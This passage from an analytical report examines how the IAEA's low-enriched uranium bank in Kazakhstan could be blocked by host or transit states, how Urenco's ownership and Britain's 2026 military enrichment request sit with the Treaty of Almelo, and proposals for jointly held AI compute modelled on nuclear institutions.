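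The IAEA describes the bank as "owned and controlled by the IAEA but operated by Kazakhstan". Article IV bars every Kazakh authority from searching, requisitioning or confiscating the uranium, and Kazakh courts cannot act against it unless the agency waives its immunity. Kazakh officials normally need the director general's consent to enter the bank, but not for safety inspections or in an actual or threatened emergency. Staff of the operator, the Ulba plant, can enter to do their normal work, but the operator must record every such entry and report it to the agency.

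Outside these protections, Kazakh law applies. Kazakhstan's regulators are responsible for safety and security at the bank, and its police guard the warehouse. The IAEA can add locks, seals and monitoring equipment, partly to detect a forcible seizure, but it has no guards of its own. Kazakhstan must keep its rules in line with the agency's safety standards. It must also make sure a licensed operator is always available, and take over the operator's duties if Ulba cannot perform them.

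The agreement exempts the IAEA's uranium from export bans, and Article II(7) forbids Kazakhstan to obstruct or restrict its movement. For these protections to apply, the shipment must meet the safety and security rules, and the IAEA must send a list of the items to be exported at least 90 days ahead and give the route and border crossing at least 30 days ahead. Even with full cooperation, a customer should therefore expect to wait three months.

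If negotiation fails, either Kazakhstan or the IAEA can take a dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Each side names one, and those two choose the third. If Kazakhstan failed to name its arbitrator within six months, or the first two could not agree on a third within another six, the president of the International Court of Justice would make the appointment. An uncooperative government could therefore delay the formation of a full tribunal by up to a year, and a reactor needing its next reload might have shut down by then.

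The agreement runs for ten years and renews for another ten unless one side gives notice a year before the end. The first term ends in January 2027, so notice was due by January 2026. If neither side gave it, the agreement will run until 2037.

Either side can also end the agreement on a year's notice if the other commits a serious breach. Kazakhstan would have to pay to move the bank abroad if it had committed the breach, but the IAEA would pay if Kazakhstan declined to renew. A Kazakh government that wanted to be rid of the bank would therefore save money by waiting for the end of a term instead of breaking the agreement.

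### Who owns the uranium when it leaves

The immunities protect the IAEA's property, but according to Rauf, the former IAEA official, a customer becomes the owner of the uranium at Oskemen. If he is right, the cylinders might lose their protection against export bans and seizure before the train leaves, just when the customer needs it.

Kazakhstan may also have a say in the sale. Article VI(5) bars the IAEA from selling its tax-free imports inside Kazakhstan without the government's consent. Such clauses are usually meant to keep international organisations from selling untaxed goods on the local market, and an arbitrator would probably not read this one as letting Kazakhstan block the sales the bank was set up to make. The government could still cite it to delay a sale.

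China's agreement has a similar problem. It defines the uranium it covers as uranium that the IAEA owns, although its preamble mentions deliveries both to and from the bank.

The IAEA could avoid all of this by keeping ownership of the cylinders until they had crossed the last transit state, but it would then bear the risk of an accident in transit. Russia and the IAEA had also argued over when ownership should pass at Angarsk.

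### What Russia and China promised

Amano, the IAEA's director general, and Sergey Kiriyenko, then the head of Rosatom, signed the Russian transit agreement at an economic forum in St Petersburg in June 2015. "Russia will ensure the safe and secure transit of IAEA LEU and equipment," the IAEA announced. FAOLEX, a UN legal database, has a summary of the *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which lists Rosatom as the responsible body and describes the agreement as open-ended. The summary mentions no exceptions, but Russia is unlikely to have given up its power to stop a dangerous shipment.

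The IAEA also needed a carrier, and Tenex signed the transit contract in September 2018 (World Nuclear News, *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*). Rosatom owns all of Tenex, so one state corporation supervises the agreement, carries the cargo and competes with other enrichment suppliers.

The Chinese agreement is also open-ended, but it is weaker. In the text published by its foreign ministry, China promises safe transit and agrees not to interfere with the cargo in any way, including by removing IAEA seals. The IAEA must give three months' notice, use a company appointed by the Chinese atomic energy authority, and pay all the costs.

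China kept several ways to refuse transit. The containers must meet Chinese standards, and the shipper needs approval from the National Nuclear Safety Administration and other regulators. The IAEA's transport standards are a minimum, so Chinese regulators can ask for more. If the IAEA thinks they are being unreasonable, Article VII provides for consultation but not arbitration. China can also end the agreement at any time on two years' notice, without giving a reason.

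### If Kazakhstan delays a release

Kazakhstan could stop a shipment at several points. Its regulator could suspend the operator's licence, Ulba's staff could take too long to weigh and sample the cylinders, or customs officials could dispute the export list. Police could close the site by declaring an emergency.

Kazakhstan would break Article II(7) if it refused outright, but might not if it objected on safety grounds. If an inspector found a damaged valve on one cylinder, Kazakhstan would be right to hold that cylinder back, and the other 19 in a typical reload might also be delayed while the operator checked them.

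The IAEA could inspect the cylinders, publish its findings and complain to its Board. It could insist that Kazakhstan replace an operator that was not doing its job. It could also start arbitration or end the agreement for breach, but either would take longer than the customer could wait. Its staff could not move the cylinders on their own, because the cranes, locomotives and border posts belong to Kazakhstan. The main protection is that Kazakhstan has little reason of its own to interfere, and would more likely do so at a neighbour's request.

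### If Russia closes its route

Russia could stop a shipment more easily, because Tenex has the transport contract and the railways and ports are Russian. Ukrainian drones have hit ports and oil terminals around St Petersburg since 2024, so Russia could reasonably decide not to send enriched uranium through those ports for a while. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether Russia was being cautious or obstructive.

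Kazakhstan has already seen how a transit state can threaten a cargo without openly breaking a treaty. Most of its oil exports travel through a pipeline to the Russian port of Novorossiysk. In July 2022, just after President Tokayev offered the European Union more energy, a Russian court ordered the pipeline to close for 30 days over its oil-spill paperwork. An appeal court replaced the order with a small fine within a week. The court may have had a genuine complaint, and the pipeline did not stop.

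The customer most at risk would be one that Russia had cut off, because the IAEA would be asking Rosatom to carry the replacement uranium. If Rosatom refused, the agency would have to ship through China. Nobody has reported a bank shipment on that route, so the agency would probably first have to get its containers approved and sign a contract with a Chinese carrier. After the train journey, the cylinders would take more than a month by sea to reach a fuel factory in western Europe. The process could easily take six months. A government that applied as soon as its supplier cut it off might still get its fuel in time, but the bank's rules require it to try other sellers first, and if that took several months, the fuel might arrive too late.

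### If China closes its route, or both do

If China alone refused transit, most customers would be little affected, because the Russian route is the one that has worked. Fuel factories in Japan or South Korea would lose a shorter route to the sea, although Russia has Pacific ports too. A Chinese refusal would matter mainly because it would leave Russia as the only route out. The IAEA could ask for consultations but could not take the matter to a tribunal. If China gave formal notice, the IAEA would have two years to arrange an alternative.

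Russia and China could both refuse transit without coordinating. Russia might cite the war while Chinese regulators were still considering a container design, and neither country would clearly have broken a promise. The uranium would remain safe and legally the IAEA's, but the customer could not get it.

The IAEA could try to supply a customer by swapping uranium instead of shipping it, as uranium companies often do to save on transport. The agency might sell 30 tonnes of its uranium to a user in Kazakhstan and buy the same amount in Europe for its customer, though it would need Kazakhstan's consent to the sale and probably its own Board's approval. A swap would get round a blocked railway but not a boycott, because a European company that could not export to the customer could hardly do so through the IAEA.

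Flying the uranium out is possible in principle. In November 1994, with Kazakhstan's agreement, the United States flew about 600 kg of weapon-grade uranium out of the same Ulba plant in Project Sapphire. One reactor reload weighs 50 times as much without its cylinders, and containers of enriched uranium must meet stricter crash standards if they travel by air. Governments might fly a reload out in an emergency, but they could not rely on doing so routinely.

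### Across the Caspian

The other route out avoids both Russia and China. It runs west by rail to the Kazakh port of Aktau, across the Caspian to Azerbaijan, by rail to Georgia and then by ship across the Black Sea. Trains from Oskemen used to cross Russian territory to reach the rest of the Kazakh network, but a railway opened in 2008 made that unnecessary.

The host state agreement does not prevent the IAEA from shipping the uranium through Azerbaijan and Georgia, because the IAEA chooses the border crossing and only has to tell Kazakhstan 30 days ahead. The Montreux Convention of 1936 lets merchant ships carry any cargo through the Turkish straits in peacetime. But Azerbaijan and Georgia have signed no agreement with the IAEA on the bank's uranium, so the cylinders would travel under each country's ordinary rules, without the promise against interference that China gave. Azerbaijan and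 Georgia would then have the leverage that Russia and China have now.

The route works for natural uranium. Kazatomprom has used it since 2018 to supply Western customers. Cameco, a Canadian company that owns 40% of a Kazakh mine, chose it in 2022 to avoid Russian railways and ports, but waited months for its uranium while officials arranged the permits. Shipments have since become more routine.

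Natural uranium is easier to move than the bank's stock because it travels as a powder in steel drums and cannot start a chain reaction by accident. The bank's enriched uranium hexafluoride needs pressure-tight cylinders inside protective casings, and under international transport rules every country along the way must approve the package design. The stock would also have to cross some 3,000 km of Kazakhstan by train before reaching the sea.

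The Caspian route is therefore a realistic alternative only if the IAEA prepares it in advance. The IAEA would need agreements with Azerbaijan and Georgia, approved containers, a carrier and preferably a trial shipment. China signed its transit agreement almost two years after Russia did, which suggests that the IAEA could not arrange all this after a customer asked for fuel.

### Consent, insurance and sanctions

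Governments that never handle the cylinders may also have some control over the bank. Countries that export uranium often require buyers to get their consent before passing it on. The IAEA refused to give its suppliers that right over the bank's uranium, but it may have accepted other conditions when it bought the material.

Any Russian condition on the bank's uranium would matter most for the 42 tonnes that a Russian plant enriched for Kazatomprom. If the IAEA accepted such a condition, Russia could object to a delivery of that uranium even if the train went through China. The agency could reduce the problem by shipping Orano's 48 tonnes first.

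American law now treats the two batches differently as well. Since August 2024 the United States has banned imports of uranium enriched in Russia, with waivers possible until 2028. A customer whose fuel is made in an American factory would probably need a waiver to send the 42 tonnes of Russian-enriched uranium there. Congress aimed the ban at Rosatom's income and almost certainly did not have the bank in mind, but the ban covers nearly half the bank's stock.

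Carriers and insurers can stop a shipment without a government order. The largest container lines stopped taking bookings to and from Russia in March 2022. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned Rosatom's chief executive and other managers, but not the corporation itself. The IAEA does not have to follow American sanctions, but the banks and shipping companies it needs usually comply with them.

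Insurers also want to know who would pay for an accident, and the rules differ by country. Kazakhstan belongs to the Vienna Convention on nuclear liability and to a 1997 protocol that raised the compensation. Russia has belonged to the convention since 2005 but not to the protocol, according to the IAEA's treaty list. China had joined no nuclear liability convention when it signed the transit agreement in 2017, so the agreement leaves any claim to whatever law is in force at the time. An insurer would probably charge more for that uncertainty or ask China for a guarantee.

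These obstacles make shipment harder but not impossible. Russian enriched uranium kept reaching European and American power companies by ship from St Petersburg after 2022 because they still needed it. The IAEA could probably find a carrier for the bank's uranium too, at extra cost.

### Russian and Chinese interests in Kazakhstan's nuclear industry

Russia could hold up shipments from the fuel bank without closing its own railway if it could persuade Kazakhstan to delay them, and its ties to Kazakhstan's nuclear industry give it ways to apply pressure. Russian plants enrich the uranium for Kazakhstan's fuel factory. Rosatom owns shares in several Kazakh uranium mines through a subsidiary, Uranium One. In June 2025 Kazakhstan chose Rosatom to lead the construction of its first large nuclear power station, near Lake Balkhash, which will tie the two countries together for decades through loans,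 fuel and maintenance.

Kazakhstan has also depended on Russia for its security. When riots spread across the country in January 2022, Tokayev asked for help, and Russian-led troops arrived within days and left after about two weeks. Under the host state agreement, Kazakh police guard the warehouse. In a worse crisis, they might have to guard it alongside troops from Russia, which is a transit state for the fuel bank.

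Chinese companies are expanding their role in Kazakhstan's nuclear industry. The state-owned nuclear company CGN holds 49% of a factory on Ulba's site, close to the bank, that makes fuel assemblies and sells them to Chinese power stations. At the end of 2024, Uranium One agreed to sell its shares in two Kazakh mines to Chinese state companies. Kazakhstan has also picked the China National Nuclear Corporation to build its second nuclear power station.

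Article XVII of the host state agreement offers some protection against a neighbour gaining influence over the bank's operator, Ulba. Kazakhstan and the IAEA must both agree to any change in Ulba's organisation or resources that might affect the bank. But the article does not mention a change of ownership or cover the rest of Kazakhstan's nuclear industry. If Kazakh ministers were worried about a reactor loan, they could delay a shipment without changing anything at Ulba.

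There is no sign that Russia or China has used its influence against the bank. Because the two compete, Kazakhstan can use an offer from one to bargain with the other, which it could not do if Russia had all the contracts. It has also kept Western partners and still sells much of its uranium to Europe and North America.

### What has changed since 2022

The three agreements have not changed since Russia invaded Ukraine, and relations between Kazakhstan and the IAEA look normal. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, toured the bank in April 2023 and signed a five-year cooperation plan, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan and IAEA agreement to strengthen nuclear cooperation* (2023). The agency's experts returned to the site for a safety review in September 2025, four months before the deadline for ending the host state agreement.

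The IAEA can count on Russia's goodwill less than it could at the signing in Astana, where Amano thanked Russia for allowing transit. Russia had made the transit agreement quickly. In November 2024 Russia responded to the American import ban by restricting its own exports of enriched uranium to the United States, though companies could still apply for a licence. This showed that Russia was willing to use enriched uranium in a political dispute while leaving room for sales it wanted to make.

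### What interference would cost

The bank's best protection may be the damage a country would do to itself by refusing to release the fuel or let it through. Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer, and foreign power companies buy from it partly because they consider it reliable. If it withheld the IAEA's uranium, its customers would wonder about their own deliveries. Kazakhstan has also built its diplomacy on giving up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. Representatives of all five permanent members of the Security Council attended the signing of the bank agreement, according to Interfax's *Kazakhstan and IAEA sign accord to create intl LEU bank* (2015), so a breach would embarrass Kazakhstan in front of its most important partners.

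This argument is weaker for Russia. It also sells reactors and fuel abroad and wants to look dependable, but it has already accepted heavy sanctions and the loss of most of its European gas market for the war, so it probably would not give up much to avoid criticism over one shipment. China is somewhere in between, because it is a growing exporter of reactors and has no open quarrel with the IAEA. Reputation protects the bank only if other governments can recognise interference. A ban on exports to a named country would be obvious, but a two-month argument over a container certificate might go unnoticed outside Vienna.

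Other reserves make a blocked shipment less serious. Besides the 120 tonnes at Angarsk, the IAEA lists a British guarantee of enrichment services and an American stock of LEU. A country that Russia had cut off could ask the United States or Britain, and one that the United States had cut off could ask for the Russian uranium. In each case the customer would depend on a single government. The IAEA bank was meant to avoid this dependence, and under its rules no government can veto a release, but its uranium still has to cross Russia or China.

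## 2013–2026: Urenco's share sale and Britain's request for military enrichment

Every shareholder in Urenco has come from Britain, Germany or the Netherlands. In 2013 that looked likely to change, because the owners of all three national shares were willing to sell. Hibbs and Rengifo wrote that Urenco had a capacity of 16.9 million SWU a year at the end of 2012 and nearly 30% of the world market. They cited estimates that the company might be worth about $15 billion.

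### The attempt to sell

The British government, which was selling public assets to reduce the national debt, announced in April 2013 that the other two governments had agreed to let it go ahead with selling its Urenco shares. RWE and E.ON, the utilities that share the German third, had wanted to sell for more than a decade, and Germany's decision in 2011 to give up nuclear power made them more determined. In 2012 the Dutch government still wanted to keep the existing owners for security reasons, but in May 2013 it agreed to sell, subject to conditions. Dutch officials said the shares would fetch more if all three owners sold together, because the buyer would then control the company. Ownership in equal thirds had prevented anyone from having that control since 1971.

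A sale needed the consent of the Joint Committee, which must approve any change in the ownership of the joint companies. The buyer did not have to come from one of the three countries, because Article I(3) of the treaty, in the text from Her Majesty's Stationery Office, sets no nationality requirement for the companies that hold the shares. Press reports named possible buyers in Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

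Hibbs and Rengifo thought it unlikely that a foreign owner would get hold of centrifuge secrets or push for an enrichment plant in its own country, as some feared. Shareholders have no seat on the committee that supervises ETC, the centrifuge maker, and a plant in a new country would need the votes of all three Almelo governments. But they thought private owners from outside might press the Joint Committee to relax its oversight, and they suggested a new agreement to spell out the governments' rights.

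The Dutch government wanted the rights of the three governments to override those of shareholders. The governments would approve each shareholder and the size of its holding, and could take away its voting rights. They could dismiss directors who put security at risk, veto later share sales, and oversee new enrichment contracts and the disposal of radioactive waste. The other sellers and some interested buyers replied that nobody would want the shares on those terms. A buyer would have paid for control of Urenco while the three governments kept most of it.

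In September 2013, the German government answered questions from the Left party about a stock-market flotation, in the Bundestag's *Möglicher Börsengang der Urananreicherungsfirma URENCO* (2013). The three governments were still negotiating in October. In the Bundestag's *Bieterverfahren zum Verkauf der Urananreicherungsanlagen der Firma URENCO* (2014), the party cited a Süddeutsche Zeitung report that companies were bidding. A later Bundestag paper still described Urenco as up for sale.

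No sale went through. In June 2026 the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, still described Urenco's ownership as split into the same equal thirds (*Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2026). It is unclear why the plan lapsed. The Dutch conditions probably put buyers off, and the weak market for enrichment after the Fukushima accident would have lowered the price.

Britain could have sold its shares without losing its rights under the treaty, which belong to the government and not to the shareholder. But if the sale had gone through and given the Dutch a say over new enrichment contracts, they might have had a clearer way to object when Britain later asked Urenco for help with military fuel.

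### Britain's plan to make military fuel again

Britain made HEU for military use at Capenhurst between 1955 and 1962. Since then it has relied on the United States for HEU under their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* links the new British plan to doubts about that supply. The United States stopped making HEU in 1992, has no plant that can make it, and fuels its own navy with HEU it no longer needs for weapons. It has hired BWXT to build a pilot military enrichment plant, but this will not help Britain soon.

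In November 2024 the British government announced a plan to rebuild a fuel cycle for defence reactors, though accounts differ on how firm the plan was. The International Panel on Fissile Materials says Britain intended to rebuild it, while Berendsen wrote that Britain would look into the possibilities.

Britain was also paying for a civil project at the same site, Capenhurst. In May 2024 it had allocated £196 million to Urenco for a plant to make high-assay low-enriched uranium, which is enriched to just under 20%, for new types of power reactor. The UK Government's *Statement on civil nuclear fuel use* describes the aim as supplying Western customers from 2031, because only Russia sells this fuel commercially. The project is separate from the defence plan, although both involve higher enrichment than Urenco's usual product.

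### What the partners said in 2026

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had formally asked for its support in re-establishing a fuel cycle "for reactor fuel for defence purposes". Berendsen wrote to the Dutch parliament the same day, on behalf of four members of the cabinet. He gave three reasons for accepting the request: Britain had reserved the right to use Urenco's technology for national defence when the partners founded the company, Urenco was obliged to cooperate, and its involvement was compatible with international law. He added that the British plan contributed to the collective security of the Netherlands and its allies, and that the cabinet would say nothing more about Britain's nuclear defence programme.

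An accompanying memo, quoted by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, said that the request was compatible with the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Almelo but that further details had to stay secret. The government did not say it would ask parliament for its approval.

Some newspapers went further than Berendsen's letter. *Den Haag hängt mit drin*, in the left-wing German daily *junge Welt*, reported that the Dutch government had agreed to let Urenco supply enriched uranium to the British armed forces from 1 September. The letter contains no start date and no formal approval. The date also fits poorly with the plan, because nobody could build a plant for weapon-grade uranium in two months. It might refer to the start of Urenco's assistance or to deliveries of ordinary LEU, but the letter mentions neither.

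The German government had shown little interest in supervising Urenco's plans. In March 2026, before the request became public, it told the Bundestag in *Aktuelle Entwicklungen bei der Uranium Enrichment Company* (2026) that it and its partner governments monitored the company only to prevent proliferation, and that business decisions were up to Urenco. When asked about higher enrichment at Capenhurst, the government referred members to British government and company websites.

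Over the summer, according to taz's *Schleichende Militarisierung von Urenco*, the German government told Mareike Hermeier, a Left party member of parliament, that Britain did not plan to use uranium enriched in Germany for the defence programme. Neither the government nor Urenco would tell taz whether Urenco's research company at Gronau would supply knowledge or services. Its involvement would matter more than the origin of the uranium, because the company does much of the group's research. The state ministry that supervises the Gronau plant said it did not know whether the company was involved. RWE and E.ON declined to comment.

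Urenco told taz that the British government had set the requirement and that the company had not started the project. By mid-August Hermeier was preparing further questions about the position Germany had taken and the enrichment level Britain wanted. The governments had not published a Joint Committee decision, a contract or a building date.

### Submarine fuel and the wording of Article VI

British submarines run on weapon-grade HEU, which lets a small reactor operate for many years without refuelling. Britain could therefore make submarine fuel and bomb material in the same machines, and the two would differ only in how Britain later used them. France uses LEU in its naval reactors, and Russia is believed to use HEU below weapon grade.

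The Treaty of Almelo depends on that difference. In Article VI(2) the governments promise that the joint companies will not make weapon-grade uranium "for the manufacture of nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Submarine fuel is neither, even if the submarine carries nuclear missiles. The American plant at Eunice could not lawfully make such fuel, because its uranium must be for peaceful use and submarine propulsion is a military use. A partner in Urenco therefore has more freedom to make submarine fuel than a country that only hosts one of its plants.

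Article VI(1) bars all three governments from using the shared technology to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty defines this as a country that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which includes West Germany and the Netherlands. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, so the article does not restrict Britain's own weapons programme.

The remaining gap is in Article III, which bans work outside the partnership only for commercial use. The International Panel on Fissile Materials concludes that Britain could build a separate military plant outside Urenco, exempt from both the ban in Article VI(2) and the treaty's safeguards. The Treaty of Cardiff does not close this gap, because its rule against making weapon-grade uranium for weapons applies to France but not Britain.

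The legal position depends on which plant Britain uses.

| | Urenco's own plant at Capenhurst | A separate British military plant |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-grade uranium for submarines | Allowed | Allowed |
| Weapon-grade uranium for warheads | Banned by Article VI(2) | Not banned |
| Safeguards under the treaty | Required | Not required |
| Supply | Urenco must try to meet British orders for enrichment | No right to centrifuges from ETC |

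A separate plant could be small. If the navy needed 200 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year, making it from natural uranium would take about 39,000 SWU, less than 0.25% of Urenco's 2012 capacity. Starting from 4% LEU would take about 13,000 SWU.

This is why the Laka Foundation, quoted by junge Welt, was not reassured to hear that military enrichment would happen only at Capenhurst. It saw no reason why uranium enriched to 4.5% at Almelo or Gronau could not go to Capenhurst for further enrichment. A shipment from Gronau to Capenhurst stays within the three countries, so the Joint Committee would not have to approve it as an export. The only public assurance against such a shipment is the German government's answer about Britain's plans, and those plans could change.

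### Why safeguards might not apply

Article VII requires "appropriate safeguards procedures" to verify that the partners keep the promises in Article VI. In 1970 these were Euratom's procedures and Britain's own, plus any the IAEA might add. Since Britain left Euratom, its national regulator has checked nuclear material at Capenhurst, alongside the IAEA. But as a nuclear-weapon state, Britain accepts IAEA safeguards voluntarily, and its agreement allows it to withdraw material from safeguards for military use. Germany and the Netherlands may not remove material for weapons.

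The International Panel on Fissile Materials thinks the treaty would in practice stop Britain from taking Urenco's plant off the list of sites under safeguards. But if the plant made military material, Britain could lawfully withdraw that material from safeguards afterwards. The panel expects Urenco's other owners to refuse such an arrangement, which is one reason it considers a separate plant more practical.

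Without safeguards, other countries would have to trust Britain's account of where the uranium went. Britain, France, Russia and the United States each observe a voluntary moratorium on making uranium and plutonium for weapons. A British plant making weapon-grade uranium for submarines would not break that moratorium, but Britain would need a way to show that none of the uranium reached its warheads. Navies keep the design of their reactor fuel secret, so inspectors could not easily track the uranium into a submarine.

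### Could the partners stop it?

Hermeier told taz that the Treaty of Almelo contains the principle of unanimity, "also ein Veto-Recht" ("that is, a right of veto"). German anti-nuclear groups have urged their government to use that veto. In the reading of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, however, neither the Joint Committee nor the committee that supervises ETC has an explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member government. The partners could block the plan only as owners of ETC, by telling their representatives to vote against supplying the machines.

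A country can veto only what the treaty puts to a vote. A separate plant in Britain would not need one, because it would involve no export from the three countries and no new site for a joint company. So the panel is probably right about a separate plant. Hermeier's argument is stronger if Britain wants to use Urenco's own plant, because questions about safeguards and the sites of major new Urenco facilities do go to the committee.

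Article IV(2) bars the partners from using each other's information outside the joint work without agreement. This gives Hermeier another argument, which the panel does not discuss. Modern centrifuges combine the work of all three countries, so a British military plant would seem to need such an agreement. The reservation that Berendsen mentioned may be one, but the panel could not tell whether anyone had written it down. Junge Welt's claim that Britain had a passage on military enrichment inserted in the treaty is wrong, because the published text contains none.

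Berendsen did not explain why Urenco is "obliged" to cooperate either. The closest rule is the joint companies' duty under Article III(1)(b) to supply customers in the three countries, which could include the British defence ministry. That would explain an obligation to enrich uranium at Capenhurst, but not one to help build a separate plant.

If one of the partners refused, a tribunal would probably never decide who was right, because any of them could refuse arbitration on security grounds in a dispute about military fuel.

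Blocking the plan through ETC would also be harder than it sounds. Urenco and Orano each own half of ETC, so either could deadlock it. The French government could act through Orano, but it is very unlikely to object, because its own ETC plant already supplies uranium for French naval reactors. The Dutch and German governments, which have the most reason to object, have less power to block the plan. The Dutch state owns a third of Urenco, and so in effect a sixth of ETC, but whether that is enough to decide Urenco's vote depends on the company's internal rules. The German government owns no shares and would have to persuade two utilities that have been trying to leave the business.

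### Did equal ownership restrain Britain?

Equal ownership seems to have influenced how Britain could proceed more than whether it could. Britain had to ask its partners for help, and they obtained assurances that the work would not be done at Almelo and that German-enriched uranium would not be used. If the International Panel on Fissile Materials is right that the other owners would not accept military production inside Urenco, they may also push Britain into paying for a separate plant. That would protect Urenco's civil status but put the uranium beyond the treaty's safeguards.

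The treaty's wording mattered more. The negotiators in 1970 listed specific bans and left out Britain's military use, so the unanimity rule had little to apply to. The Netherlands clearly had a vote in the Brazil dispute, but it may not have had one in 2026.

The case is a weak test of the owners' power, however, because the Dutch government supported the British plan. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it had reasons to want a stronger British navy, and it could have exaggerated its legal obligation so that a controversial decision would look unavoidable. A government that opposed the plan would have had grounds to demand the founding reservation in writing, to argue from Article IV(2) and to delay the centrifuges in ETC. It might still have lost, but Britain would have faced a long delay.

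Dutch members of parliament cannot easily judge how much choice their government had, because that depends on the unpublished terms of a 1970 understanding. They may not learn those terms, since Laka has already lost one court case over the Joint Committee's papers.

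## 2023–2026: proposals for jointly held AI compute

Several researchers have proposed that governments jointly hold AI compute, and some explicitly compare it with uranium. None of these plans has faced a dispute like those over Brazil or Eurodif, so we can judge them only by their terms: who would own the chips, who would vote, and who would receive the models.

### A single facility for the world

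*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the most centralised proposal. It was motivated by concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. All the world's advanced AI development would take place in one heavily guarded facility, and member governments would ban it everywhere else. Cloud companies would have to refuse any training run above 10^24 operations (single steps of arithmetic). Members would also deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join.

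A monopoly would make cheating easier to spot, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report argued in 1946. But the report proposed spreading nuclear plants among countries, while MAGIC would concentrate everything at one site. MAGIC's main protection is a neutral host, such as Singapore. A small host would be less likely than a great power to misuse the facility, but it would struggle to defend the facility against a great power.

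Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines and later including income from more general systems. Only vetted researchers would see the work, which would put most members in a position similar to that of Eurodif's foreign partners. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rule and set aside political feasibility. Their precedents are the physics laboratory CERN, the fusion project ITER, the secrecy of the Manhattan Project and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals.

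They also mention a "compute bank" that outside researchers could use remotely while its operators monitored what they did. Unlike the IAEA's fuel bank, which supplies the uranium itself, the compute bank would keep its chips and give customers only remote access to them.

### The comparison between compute and uranium

Sastry and colleagues compared AI compute to uranium in 2024. Mining companies turn ore into a uranium concentrate called yellowcake, which is then enriched. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that may or may not be dangerous. Both processes are difficult and expensive, and outsiders can monitor both.

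They acknowledge that the match is inexact. Chips process data, so a chip is more like a centrifuge, a data centre is more like an enrichment plant, and a trained model is more like enriched uranium. On this version of the analogy, a Urenco for AI would own data centres, and a close equivalent of the fuel bank would store models.

The paper mostly uses the comparison with nuclear material to argue for better accounting of chips. Governments could give chips serial numbers and track them from the factory to the data centre, using inspections and satellite images as they do for nuclear material. Chipmaking is also more concentrated than the production of dual-use nuclear goods. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting governments, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

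Sastry and colleagues also list where the analogy fails:

- Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect at a border, and inspectors cannot use many of the techniques that work on uranium.
- Enriched uranium has a few uses, but a capable model has many.
- Knowing how a nuclear weapon works is often not enough to build one, whereas someone with a model's weights and moderate expertise can skip the expensive training.

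The Khan leak partly weakens the last contrast, because stolen centrifuge designs helped Pakistan. But Pakistan still had to buy parts and build a plant, while a thief with model weights would need far less equipment.

This comparison is about monitoring, so it offers little guidance on shared ownership. The same authors separately discuss a "CERN for AI", in which countries would pool money for a large computing cluster. They do not endorse the idea, and they say there is no widespread agreement on how to govern such a project. The project could train the most advanced models, work on safety or provide computing time to researchers. Members might use its models through a controlled online service, or licensed bodies in each country might receive the weights.

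Sastry and colleagues also describe a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the newest AI chips at market prices, then sell or lease them at a pace that society could cope with. In one example, the managers would meet every six months and might fill only half of each customer's order. This power to refuse customers is almost the opposite of the purpose of the IAEA's fuel bank, which exists so that a customer can get fuel when others refuse to supply it. The paper compares the reserve with oil reserves and central banks, and warns that it could give its managers excessive power.

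### An alliance in which the United States decides

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who helped write the 2024 paper, borrowed more heavily from nuclear institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which describes four institutions. National regulators would oversee the largest training runs, and an International AI Agency would check that the regulators were doing their job. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would deny advanced chips to countries outside that system. Finally, the United States, its allies and leading companies would jointly build very large computing clusters and train models on them.

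Only the last of these involves shared custody, and Belfield's main model for it is the F-35 fighter programme rather than a nuclear project. In that programme, American allies pay different amounts and get different levels of access to the technology, the contracts and the aircraft. The joint clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. He expects the American government to make the decisions after informing or consulting its allies, and to have the greatest access to the AI models. He considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks each could lead to deadlock or let others outvote the United States.

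Belfield ranks this partnership above purely private or national projects for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks it below a national project for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and some depend on the allies having real influence. For example, he argues that rivals would fear a surprise attack less because the United States would find it hard to win over its allies in secret. But allies with no vote and no data centres on their own territory could not stop an attack if the United States did not consult them.

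The allies could threaten to leave, most effectively before they had paid. After that, their chips would be on American soil, much as Iran's money was in France when Iran fell out with Eurodif. Belfield also points out that allies control essential parts of the chip industry, including the Dutch chipmaking-machine company ASML and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC. They could form their own project, but he considers this a poor second choice, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American protection. The Carnegie Endowment's 2026 paper on a compute coalition is more optimistic about the leverage of smaller holders.

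Belfield also mentions a discouraging nuclear precedent in a footnote. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States then shut them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

### A partnership without the superpowers

In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues proposed a partnership that would exclude the United States and China. Its members would be "AI bridge powers", countries with skilled researchers and some compute but too little to compete alone. They would build a few main facilities on their own territory and gradually reduce their use of rented foreign compute.

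Members could contribute money, chips, data or researchers, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they gave, much as Eurodif's partners could take uranium in proportion to their shares. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The proposal cites CERN, Airbus, ITER, the Human Genome Project and the satellite organisation Intelsat as precedents. It calls for governments to supervise managers who can act quickly without waiting for consensus, but does not specify how many votes each government should have.

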